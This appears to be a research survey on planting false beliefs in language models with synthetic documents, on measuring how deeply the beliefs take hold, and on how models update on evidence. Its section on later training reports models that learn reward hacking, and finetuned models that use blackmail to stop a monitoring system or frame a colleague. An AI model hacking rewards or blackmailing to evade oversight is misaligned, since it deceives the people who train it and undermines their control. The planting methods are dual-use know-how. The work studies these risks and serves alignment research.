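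Finetuned models also mostly kept their claims through four rounds of debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, sometimes defending them with details from the invented world, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. In the published debate with the finetuned model, Claude mainly argued that such a narrow vote could hardly have had such swift legal consequences. A person who correctly remembered a surprising vote would be right to resist that argument. The debate therefore mostly tests whether a claim withstands objections to its plausibility, rather than evidence against it.

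Evidence had a larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, finetuned models became much less likely to assert the planted claim. But when the researchers gave an unmodified model a search result that supported the falsehood, it often accepted the falsehood, even though it had known the truth. The two effects were about equally large for most types of claim. Since a web page can also lead a model to abandon real knowledge, abandoning a planted belief for the same reason does not show that the belief is shallow.

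The finetuned models might also have been only pretending. Slocum and colleagues compared them with an unmodified model told to pretend the claims were true. The pretending model answered direct questions as if it believed the claims, but did so less consistently when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The researchers then invented situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the pretending model dropped the falsehood much more often than the finetuned one.

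Making the model reason for longer did not consistently weaken the planted beliefs. The researchers tested six claims on Qwen3-32B, asking it to think for up to 30 steps or for imagined periods of up to a full working day. They also forced it to use an exact number of reasoning tokens. The model changed sides in 10% or less of its reasoning texts, usually towards the truth on egregiously false claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself, so it doesn't show what newer models that can reason productively for much longer would do.

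Beliefs in egregious claims remained brittle. A model finetuned on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be true, neither prompting nor finetuning reliably made them choose an egregious falsehood. These models resemble Schwitzgebel's cases of in-between believing, because they act on the planted claim in some situations and on older knowledge in others.

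### What makes planting work?

The probability that a model assigns to a false answer before finetuning predicts fairly well how deeply finetuning will plant the false claim. It accounts for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Models usually began to accept claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious claims needed more.

Variety in the training texts especially affected how well the planted belief generalized. Slocum and colleagues compared 40,000 paraphrases of a single description with 40,000 documents written from many different prompts. The two sets worked about equally well on direct questions, but variety helped greatly on Fermi estimates and other indirect tests. Direct questions alone would have missed this difference.

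Across open models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, planted beliefs were as strong or stronger in larger models. They were also strong in GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study, which the researchers trained on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Teaching a model about synthetic document finetuning before planting the beliefs made no difference to their strength. GPT-4.1 is well behind the frontier models of late 2026, so the trend with size is only weak evidence about those models.

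### Why a probe cannot settle the matter

Ordinary probes classified planted claims as true in both prompted and finetuned models, except for the most egregious claims. This counts against the probes, because prompted models often abandoned the same claims when told to say what they really believed. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a comment on an earlier set of such tests, argues that putting a falsehood in the system prompt does not create the kind of belief that matters. If a prompted model scores highly on a test of belief, the test has produced a false positive. By that standard, Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality and their ordinary probe are weak evidence on their own, and most of the evidence that finetuning differs from prompting comes from the robustness tests.

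The researchers also ran a stricter test, adversarial probing, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary probe is trained on general knowledge and then used to classify the planted claims. An adversarial probe is also trained on planted falsehoods labelled "false", so the training can search for any single direction that distinguishes them from truths. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts by the same method and added 20 unplanted facts. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. They included the planted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

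These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods. They failed only on claims planted by finetuning, missing every one about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. They still distinguished subtle and egregious claims from real knowledge.

That doesn't prove the model disbelieved them. Synthetic documents describe their claims as surprising far more often than ordinary web text does. When Slocum and colleagues broke an adversarial probe into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to things being normal or conventional. The probe may therefore have picked out claims that the documents presented as surprising, which the model could still believe, just as people can believe news they remember being astonished by.

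A planted claim that is indistinguishable from knowledge is also weak evidence that the model believes it. If the claim is about events after the cutoff, the model may believe it, but it also had nothing to contradict the claim and often found it plausible beforehand. Planting false facts may also affect the model's other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training made true and false statements in general harder to separate with a linear probe, which would make later probe readings less trustworthy.

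### Planted beliefs and later training

All these tests examine a model after training. But a model's beliefs should also affect what it learns next, and planted beliefs have failed most clearly at this.

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to get the score without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. This is called reward hacking. Models that learn it sometimes become misaligned in unrelated situations, where they deceive users, help with harmful requests or undermine human oversight. Developers can prevent this spread by stating in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model then learns to hack without becoming broadly misaligned.

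In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a planted belief could replace the prompt. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents totaling about 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The documents described a world in which developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One was a magazine article dated 2035 about how the field had come to value reward hacking.

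In behavioural tests, the finetuned model endorsed the planted view far more than the original did, across direct questions, indirect tasks and debates. It also judged examples of reward hacking from its later training more favourably. Jose and Stastny then trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that hacking was the way to score.

The planted belief did not prevent misalignment. The researchers combined ten measures of misalignment into a score from 0 to 1, including whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct and whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that learned to hack without any inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five training runs. Those with the planted belief scored higher, between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. Otherwise unmodified models given an inoculation prompt scored close to models that had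 never learned to hack.

Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model much more likely to blackmail. Excluding the blackmail scenario, learning to hack raised the finetuned model's score by 0.134, from 0.298 to 0.432, but the original model's by only 0.033. The documents therefore seem to have amplified the spread of misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that they may have strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misbehaviour.

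Planted documents can steer later learning in other cases. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models which hack rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, a model finetuned on these documents gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices much more often. Hacking without the documents had little such effect. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that models could adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on which synthetic documents they had been trained on beforehand. Jose and Stastny conclude that finetuning at this scale can create new associations more easily than override old ones. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp, since the failed documents were also meant to create a new association, between hacking and helpfulness.

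The result means that a planted claim can score well on generality and robustness while the associations it was meant to displace remain. Belief depth therefore needs a fourth measure, whether the claim changes what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny did not use truth probes, so their experiment did not test internal representation. Even a good probe result might not have warned them about the remaining associations, because a probe that classifies "reward hacking is helpful" as true does not measure what else the model associates with hacking.

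This failure may not extend to every planted fact. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated factual claims and warned that planting values might be different, and whether reward hacking is good behaviour is partly a question of values. Some of the test questions concerned invented history, such as whether an engineering body had published a standard on this kind of testing. A model could accept that history and still associate cheating with bad character. The experiment also used only one model and one set of coding problems.

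### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

Planting a belief only shallowly may also be harmful in itself. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on wrong answers that had no harmful content. They found that the more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more broadly misaligned it became.

The researchers began with questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times, making them more wrong each time. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels by how wrong they were. When one smaller model was asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, its answer was Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle level, and a tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest.

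The researchers finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on one level of wrongness at a time and then asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60% after training on the most wrong. The model's general knowledge remained largely intact. In all four subjects, misalignment correlated strongly with how little the original model had believed the training answers.

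The finetuned models were also inconsistent about what was true. Their free answers to held-out questions were about as wrong as their training answers, but when they had to choose among six options, their probabilities still favoured the true answer. The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly a truth probe separated answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement among these three results internal inconsistency and think it may cause the misalignment.

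The first experiment can't establish that, because the answers that a model disbelieves most are also the most absurd. Training on confident nonsense might teach a model to play a dishonest or careless character, whatever it believes. A second experiment kept the false claim the same. The researchers chose 12 facts that the original model believed, including that Britain voted to leave the European Union, and produced two sets of false answers for each. For one set, they instructed a model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent account of a world where Remain had won and told it that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before finetuning on the questions and answers alone.

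On 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent account led to less misalignment. The researchers used a truth probe to measure how much of the original belief survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

A positive value means the model still ranks the truth above the planted claim. Most models trained on the coherent accounts fell below zero. Excluding Pluto, an outlier, the correlation between surviving belief and misalignment was 0.96 for the instructed answers and 0.80 for the coherent accounts.

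This is better evidence that disbelief matters, but the probe results differed between the two experiments. Misalignment was highest where the probe was worst at separating the trained answers from the truth in the first experiment, and where it was best at separating them in the second. Defining inconsistency as a disagreement between some pair of measures covers both cases, but then no single probe reading indicates danger. The two sets of answers also differed in style, not just in what the model came to believe. Content filters couldn't identify the riskier set, and flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any set.

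Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test synthetic document finetuning. Because the documents it uses describe a coherent world, the method should behave more like the gentler of the two they tested. Egregious claims should carry the most risk because they conflict with what the model already knows. The same concern applies to honest updates. To a model whose training data ended before an event, a true report that contradicts what it knows looks just like a planted falsehood. Developers who check only that the model states the new fact would not notice if the model still disbelieved it.

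## Do warnings in training text stop a model from believing it?

Models finetuned on false text often come to assert its claims, even when the text carries a warning that it is unreliable. A person who reads "everything below is invented" and then a story about bakers heating their ovens to 450°F learns what happens in the story without concluding that real bakers do this. Developers sometimes want a model to learn about falsehoods in the same way, without believing them. A useful model knows what flat-earthers claim and what happens in novels, so both kinds of text have to be in its training data.

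Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding warnings to the top of the synthetic documents they used to plant false claims. In the short warning, they stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer one, they also summarised the invented world and identified its false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones.

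The models understood the warnings. When the researchers showed them the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily recognised the documents as false. Even a warning that announced "a fake document from Makebelievistan" reduced belief only in egregious claims. The same happened when the researchers trained the models on synthetic conversations with the warning in the user's message or the assistant's reply.

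Llama 3.3 70B rated a sample of 40 documents without warnings as highly synthetic on most subjects, often nearly as synthetic as documents with warnings. Training on the documents without warnings still changed its beliefs. After training, models rated the documents about their own planted claim as more realistic than the original model had. For some plausible claims, they rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

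The researchers did prevent belief with one instruction. They trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt listing the false facts, labelling them false, and telling the model to pretend they were true. When tested without the prompt, the model did not believe claims of any class. A similar instruction at the top of documents prevented belief only in egregious claims.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model play a role, and that training then changes how it plays that role but not its ordinary beliefs. A simpler possibility is that the model has little left to learn, because the false facts in its prompt already let it predict most of the conversation. The longer warning is evidence against this, since it also summarised the false facts but didn't prevent belief. However, a summary may leave out much of what the documents mention.

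### Credible sources and consistent documents

Models that ignore explicit warnings might still respond to subtler signs of reliability. Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite their finished documents. One set replaced all the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation. The planted beliefs were equally strong in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the beliefs on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

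How consistent and direct the documents were mattered much more. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Either making the documents consistent with the invented world or stating the claim more directly led to much stronger beliefs. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

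This combination is worrying for truth tracking, because a coordinated campaign can produce consistent and direct documents as easily as honest witnesses can. But the experiment gave the models little reason to compare sources, such as a university and an anonymous blog, because all the documents supported the same claim.

### Why might training ignore a warning?

A small calculation shows why a warning on every document may achieve so little. Suppose a document contains the claim that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F, and the model initially gives "450" a probability of 0.01. Its penalty is −log 0.01, or 4.61. Training can reduce this penalty by raising the probability of "450" only in documents that open with a warning, or by raising it however the document opens.

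If either change raises the probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.11. The two changes work equally well on the training text, because every document that mentions the temperature has a warning. Their effects differ only later, when a user asks about baking and there is no warning in the conversation.

Now suppose that a tenth of the baking texts had no warning and gave the true temperature, 350°F. A model that ignored warnings would do best by giving "450" a probability of 0.9 and "350" a probability of 0.1, for an average penalty of 0.33. Using the warnings could bring the penalty close to zero, so training would favour a model that used them.

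The arithmetic shows only that documents with warnings do not, by themselves, favour the first solution over the second. There are only conjectures about why training so often arrives at the second. Strengthening the association between cakes and 450°F may be the smaller change, because it doesn't require carrying information from the warning to every later mention of the claim. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) suggests another possible reason, which is that a warning is short and the document after it is long. Warnings do help with egregious claims, perhaps because overriding basic science everywhere should be harder than overriding a vague memory of a news event.

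Slocum and colleagues provide some indirect support. They put a tag on their synthetic documents but not on the web pages they mixed in, and this made the models less likely to bring up the planted subject in unrelated answers. When the researchers left out the web pages, the models brought it up more often again. So a model can learn to make its behaviour depend on the opening of a document when the training text includes a contrast. The web pages showed the models a contrast in what to discuss, but few would have mentioned the right temperature for a cake, so they provided almost no contrast in what was true.

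### Models can learn which sources to trust

An experiment that did include such a contrast had a different result. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in two stages. The training texts included definitions that linked a meaningless alias to a famous person, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, random strings of letters that meant nothing to the model beforehand.

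In the first stage, the model also trained on separate questions and answers that used only the aliases. The answers always fitted the person if the alias was defined with one tag, and never did if it was defined with the other. If xyz was defined as Cleopatra with the first tag, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The model could therefore predict the answers better by relying on definitions with the first tag and ignoring those with the second.

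The second stage contained only definitions, all with new aliases and people, divided equally among the two old tags and a new one. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different random tags and aliases. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage had changed how much the model learned from later text.

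The difference grew as the tags became more reliable, and it vanished when they were right only half the time. A reader who weighs sources should behave this way, but the model could rely on the tags too much. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it learned false definitions with the trusted tag better than true definitions with the distrusted one, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

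On one test, where the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did best on definitions with the new tag. It seems more like the model learned to distrust the bad source than to trust the good one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, and when they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the trusted tag than with the new one.

The paper offers a partial explanation of the main effect. Each training text pushes the model's weights in some direction. After the first stage, the push from a definition was more similar to the push from its matching questions and answers when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one, so learning a definition tagged reliable also improved the answers. The paper also tests a probe, similar to a truth probe, for reading from the model's activations which tag an alias had. The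 probe failed in the main set-up, so the model probably wasn't recalling the tag when it answered. The tag seems to have had its effect earlier, when the model learned the definition.

The experiment used toy data, and the effect depended on details such as word order. It weakened or disappeared unless the person's name came last. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters, and the researchers also found it in other models, including LLaMA2-7B.

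One small test used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" instead of random tags, and skipped the first stage. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on who an alias referred to, but not when tested on details such as the person's country. Plain negation in a short sentence therefore made some difference, but not consistently. Experiments on wording need many different claims, because a warning that goes into the details of one claim may teach a model to disbelieve that claim without teaching it to heed warnings.

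### Source labels in pretraining

Pretraining offers far more opportunity to learn about sources, because the same subjects come up in encyclopaedias, jokes, advertisements and novels. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, made this easier by putting the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top of each document. They left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens performed as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

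The website named in the prompt also affected the answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. So the model had learned that quiz answers are more often right on some sites than on others. It used this to choose what kind of text to write, which doesn't establish that it had believed 4chan less while learning from it.

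Labels can have this effect without describing reliability. Gao and colleagues replaced the website names with meaningless codes and concluded from this and other tests that the names mainly serve to group documents by source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) similarly found that full web addresses sped up pretraining, while scores for a document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. This may be because a model can tell from the text itself whether it is educational, but often can't tell who published it. But in experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text from a short prompt without one.

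### Why models can tell fiction from fact

Models trained without warning labels can still tell a user that Sherlock Holmes is fictional, although their training data includes many stories in which he is a detective in London. This is most likely because the data also contains encyclopaedia entries that call Holmes a character, biographies of Arthur Conan Doyle, and histories of London policing that never mention him. To predict all of these texts, a model must treat stories and histories differently. In finetuning on synthetic documents, by comparison, thousands of texts agree on a claim and hardly any other text in the run mentions it.

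Medical claims provide some evidence for this. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared training collections with the answers of models trained on them. Overall, the models denied unsupported medical claims in 85% of their answers and supported them in 10%. For the two models that the study examined most closely, the share of documents supporting a claim was a better predictor of how often the model asserted it than the number of such documents, which suggests that contradicting documents made a difference. This is only a correlation across a small set of claims, but it's what we would expect from the penalty in next-token prediction.

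A claim's being false does not by itself stop a model from learning it. Krestnikov's small models had shown a mild preference for correct solutions over random errors. Krestnikov also tested models of up to 3 billion parameters on false answers that followed a pattern, keeping the same set of possible wrong answers and changing only how they were selected for the training text. When the models could learn to predict the selection, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 55% to 43%, where 50% is neutral. A well-constructed fictional world is predictable in the same way, so a model can separate it from reality only by where it occurs and what contradicts it.

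### Retracted scientific papers

Retractions test the effect of warnings outside the laboratory. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice warning readers not to rely on the paper. Unlike the warnings in the finetuning experiments, this notice is missing from many texts that repeat the finding, such as old news reports and archived copies.

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 217 papers that had received wide attention online and that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. The model assessed each paper's quality 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On average, 73% of the papers scored between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

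The researchers also accidentally gave the model two papers with the retraction notice in place of the abstract. Both scored close to 1 on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 4. The model may have given them low scores only because a notice describes no research, but the scores fit the finding that models understand a warning in the prompt.

In a second test, the researchers took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were yes or partly yes. For example, the model sometimes answered that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The only evidence for this species is a forged fossil, and the paper was retracted in 2012.

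The result has several limitations. Only 3 of the 61 claims were retracted after the model's training data ended, so timing is a minor problem. A more serious one is that a retracted claim can still be true, since a bad study doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Asking about quality is also an indirect test of whether the model had learned of a retraction, and the study used one small model without web search.

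Thelwall (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* by asking three open models directly whether papers had been retracted. He used 161 widely discussed papers that had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B incorrectly classified 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%.

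The models had learned something about which papers were retracted. They identified 12% to 18% of the retracted papers and wrongly called only about 0.1% of other papers retracted. All three identified the same 14 retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. But when the models identified a retraction, they often invented the reasons for it.

Many of the wrong answers said that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. Those models may have searched the prompt instead of their memory, or they may have learned about the retraction without being able to connect it to the abstract. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the warning had no effect in training, though the reason for the error hardly matters to a user who relies on the model's summary.

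Web search helps, but tools that use it have still made many mistakes. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for 8 of the papers, while three tools designed for researchers did so for none. Some of these tools can look things up, so their errors may come from poor searching as well as poor training. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study by Yao and colleagues in which three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. All these systems are older than the leading models of late 2026.

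GPT-4o-mini expressed doubt all ten times about only five of the 61 claims. Three of those were prominent claims about COVID-19, including ones about ivermectin and face masks. OpenAI may have trained the model to be careful on that subject. But many other documents also dispute these claims, and those contradictions may have produced doubt where retraction notices had not.

### Changing how the model learns

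If a warning in the text doesn't reliably affect what a model learns, developers could try to change the learning process instead. Penman's Goggles is a small module that edits a model's training updates so that the model learns both what a document says and that the content is fictional. The documents don't need to contain a warning.

To adjust a model, a training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that would reduce the penalty. Penman used a common form of finetuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, beside them. For an input x, the output of a layer becomes

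W₀x + BAx

The Goggles module reads the input, the gradient and the current value of BAx at each token, and uses them to calculate a correction r. The program then updates A and B using g + r instead of the ordinary gradient g. After training, the developer removes the module, and the finetuned model works like any other.

The module has to learn which corrections to make, and Penman taught it in a repeated cycle:

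1. A fresh pair of matrices trains on documents about an invented subject while Goggles edits the gradients.
2. The resulting model answers questions about that subject without seeing the documents.
3. The program compares its answers with those of a teacher, which is the original model with the source text in its prompt and a note that the content is fictional.
4. The program adjusts Goggles to bring the two closer, while keeping answers to unrelated questions close to the original model's.

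The method thus uses models' ability to understand warnings in a prompt. It learns which weight changes would produce the answers that a properly warned reader gives. For training, Penman generated about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 subjects and added about as many existing documents on four other subjects.

Penman tested the module on Qwen3-8B with documents it had not seen. Two long tests each used about 10,000 documents. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other described an invented dentist in Portland. Two shorter tests used 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows how often the model treated the planted content as false.

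| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings before and after | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| In-context distillation | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Goggles, "this is fiction" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "this is a planted safety test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

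Overall, text with warnings did no better than text without them. Penman summarises the improvement as a rise from about 9% of answers to about 91%. The models kept their scores on general tests of knowledge, and their knowledge of real facts surrounding the invented ones barely changed.

In-context distillation, the strongest alternative, trains the model to imitate a teacher model that has been warned, while it learns the documents. It did at least as well as Goggles on the long tests, but it needs new questions and new teacher answers for every subject. Goggles takes about 190 hours of processor time to prepare once, and can then handle new subjects without more preparation.

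The effect also lasted. In the long tests, the share of answers that resisted the claim rose early and stayed high through 656 training steps, although every planted document asserted the claim. For comparison, Penman trained a variant of the module only on short runs. It lost much of its effect on the Sheeran documents and badly damaged the model's general abilities. Goggles edited the gradients from the planted documents throughout the long tests, so these tests don't show whether the model would keep treating Sheeran's victory as fiction if someone removed the module and continued training on the same documents.

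So far the method has worked only on one model with 8 billion parameters, and each new kind of framing requires a new module. Penman warns that the framing may not take effect if the training steps are smaller than those used to train the module, although the long tests succeeded with steps a tenth of that size.

The more basic limit for truth tracking is that Goggles relies on someone to decide in advance which documents are false. If a true report were labeled false, the module would presumably teach a model to dismiss it just as effectively. Developers could use it for retracted papers, because public databases list tens of thousands of them, but no comparable list exists for most of the false text on the web.

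## When evidence is in the prompt, do models update as much as it warrants?

Models understand a warning much better when they read it in the prompt than when they train on it, so evidence in the prompt should give them their best chance of updating well. This kind of updating is also easier to study, because the weights stay the same and researchers can compare a model's credence just before and just after it reads something. However, different methods of measuring credence don't always agree.

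### Three ways to measure a credence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in a claim is to ask it for a number between 0 and 1. This works even with commercial models whose internal workings outsiders can't inspect. However, the number is generated text, so it may reflect how people usually express confidence more than how the model would use the claim.

Researchers can instead read the probability that a model gives to each possible answer before it writes one. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the letters "A", "B" and so on. Models tend to favour certain letters whatever they stand for, so the researchers repeated each question until every answer had appeared once under every letter, and combined the results. This bias can be large. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag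 and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B play a game with two moves. The model often gave the best reply to its opponent a probability above 0.9 when that reply was called A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was called B.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for hypotheses whose test results surprise a language model. The researchers measured GPT-4o's credence in a hypothesis by asking it 30 times whether the hypothesis was true. They later concluded that this overstates belief, since a model that is 75% confident may answer "true" nearly every time if "false" is the only alternative. In a February 2026 update, they offered five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and let the model decline to comment. The option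 to decline helps distinguish balanced evidence from a lack of knowledge.

Kim and colleagues compared all three methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Some of their evidence gave the right answer only by luck, such as a passage in which someone vaguely remembers the word "mitochondria". Judging by token probabilities and repeated sampling, this evidence made the models slightly more confident, but their stated confidence did not change significantly.

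A single method can also produce inconsistent credences. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. Someone who used those probabilities as prices and bought a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it happens would spend $1.10 and get back $1 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists whenever credences break the basic rules of probability.

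Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of future events, such as how well critics would rate a film. When they asked about related events in separate chats, the models broke coherence rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one scenario out of 30. Seeing its earlier answers apparently lets a model make later ones consistent with them. This consistency is weaker than the coherence Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief, because it may come from the conversation and not from stable credences in the model.

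### Does a model follow its own likelihoods?

Applying Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of the evidence under each hypothesis, but nobody knows these likelihoods for most ordinary sentences. So Imran and colleagues take the likelihoods from the model itself and check whether its updates agree with them.

In one of their examples, a speaker says "My favourite author is" and the model can continue with Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The evidence is an earlier remark that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The researchers run the model separately to obtain three things:

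1. The prior is the probability it gives each name without the remark.
2. The likelihood is the probability it gives the remark when the text has already named the author.
3. The posterior is the probability it gives each name after the remark.

For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they then compare

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

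If a model followed Bayes' rule exactly, its observed updates would always equal the expected ones. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates across many pairs of candidates and pieces of evidence. It is 1 if the observed updates increase exactly linearly with the expected ones, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is a small example with invented numbers, where c₁ is Austen and c₂ is Shakespeare:

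| Speaker's remark | Likelihood ratio for Austen | Expected update | Odds on Austen multiply by | Observed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers social observers | 3 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Prefers long books | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Prefers verse | 1/3 | −1.10 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The correlation is high, at 0.95, but the best-fitting line through the three points has a slope of only 0.5, so this model updates about half as much as its own likelihoods warrant. A correlation measures whether larger updates go with stronger evidence, and it changes little if all the updates are too small. Researchers therefore need to report the slope too.

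Imran and colleagues calculated both from 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and conversation. Among the models they list, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size, and was significantly higher for models that did better on four of six standard benchmarks. Even the best model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

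The slopes were all below 0.5, perhaps partly because of the materials. The slope was lower where the evidence was less probable, and a whole remark is much less probable than an author's name. The researchers do not settle on a cause.

A model could score perfectly and still not track the truth, because the test doesn't measure whether its likelihoods are accurate. Suppose a model thinks a leaked memo is 50 times likelier to exist if a company is guilty, when in fact forgers produce such memos about guilty and innocent companies alike. When the model reads one, it multiplies its odds of guilt by 50. This update is coherent, but the model would have made the same update about an innocent company, so its belief fails Nozick's sensitivity condition. Coherent updating can also correct a bad prior only if the model interprets the evidence well.

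### Tests with a known right answer

Researchers can invent a situation in which they know the correct likelihoods, so they don't have to rely on the model's. Samanta and colleagues did this with seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In their simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predicts the next flip after each. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the right probability of heads after h heads in t flips is

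(1 + h) / (2 + t)

so 15 heads in 20 flips warrant a probability of 16/22, or 0.73. The models generally moved in the right direction, and the larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

The next task separates learning a hidden fact from using it. A model reads 50 film ratings by one person, who belongs to one of four types with known tastes. The model must identify the person's type and predict their rating of another film. The researchers replaced titles and genres with meaningless labels so the model couldn't use what it knew about films. They scored each answer by its distance from the Bayesian answer, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

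| Model | Error about the type of person | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

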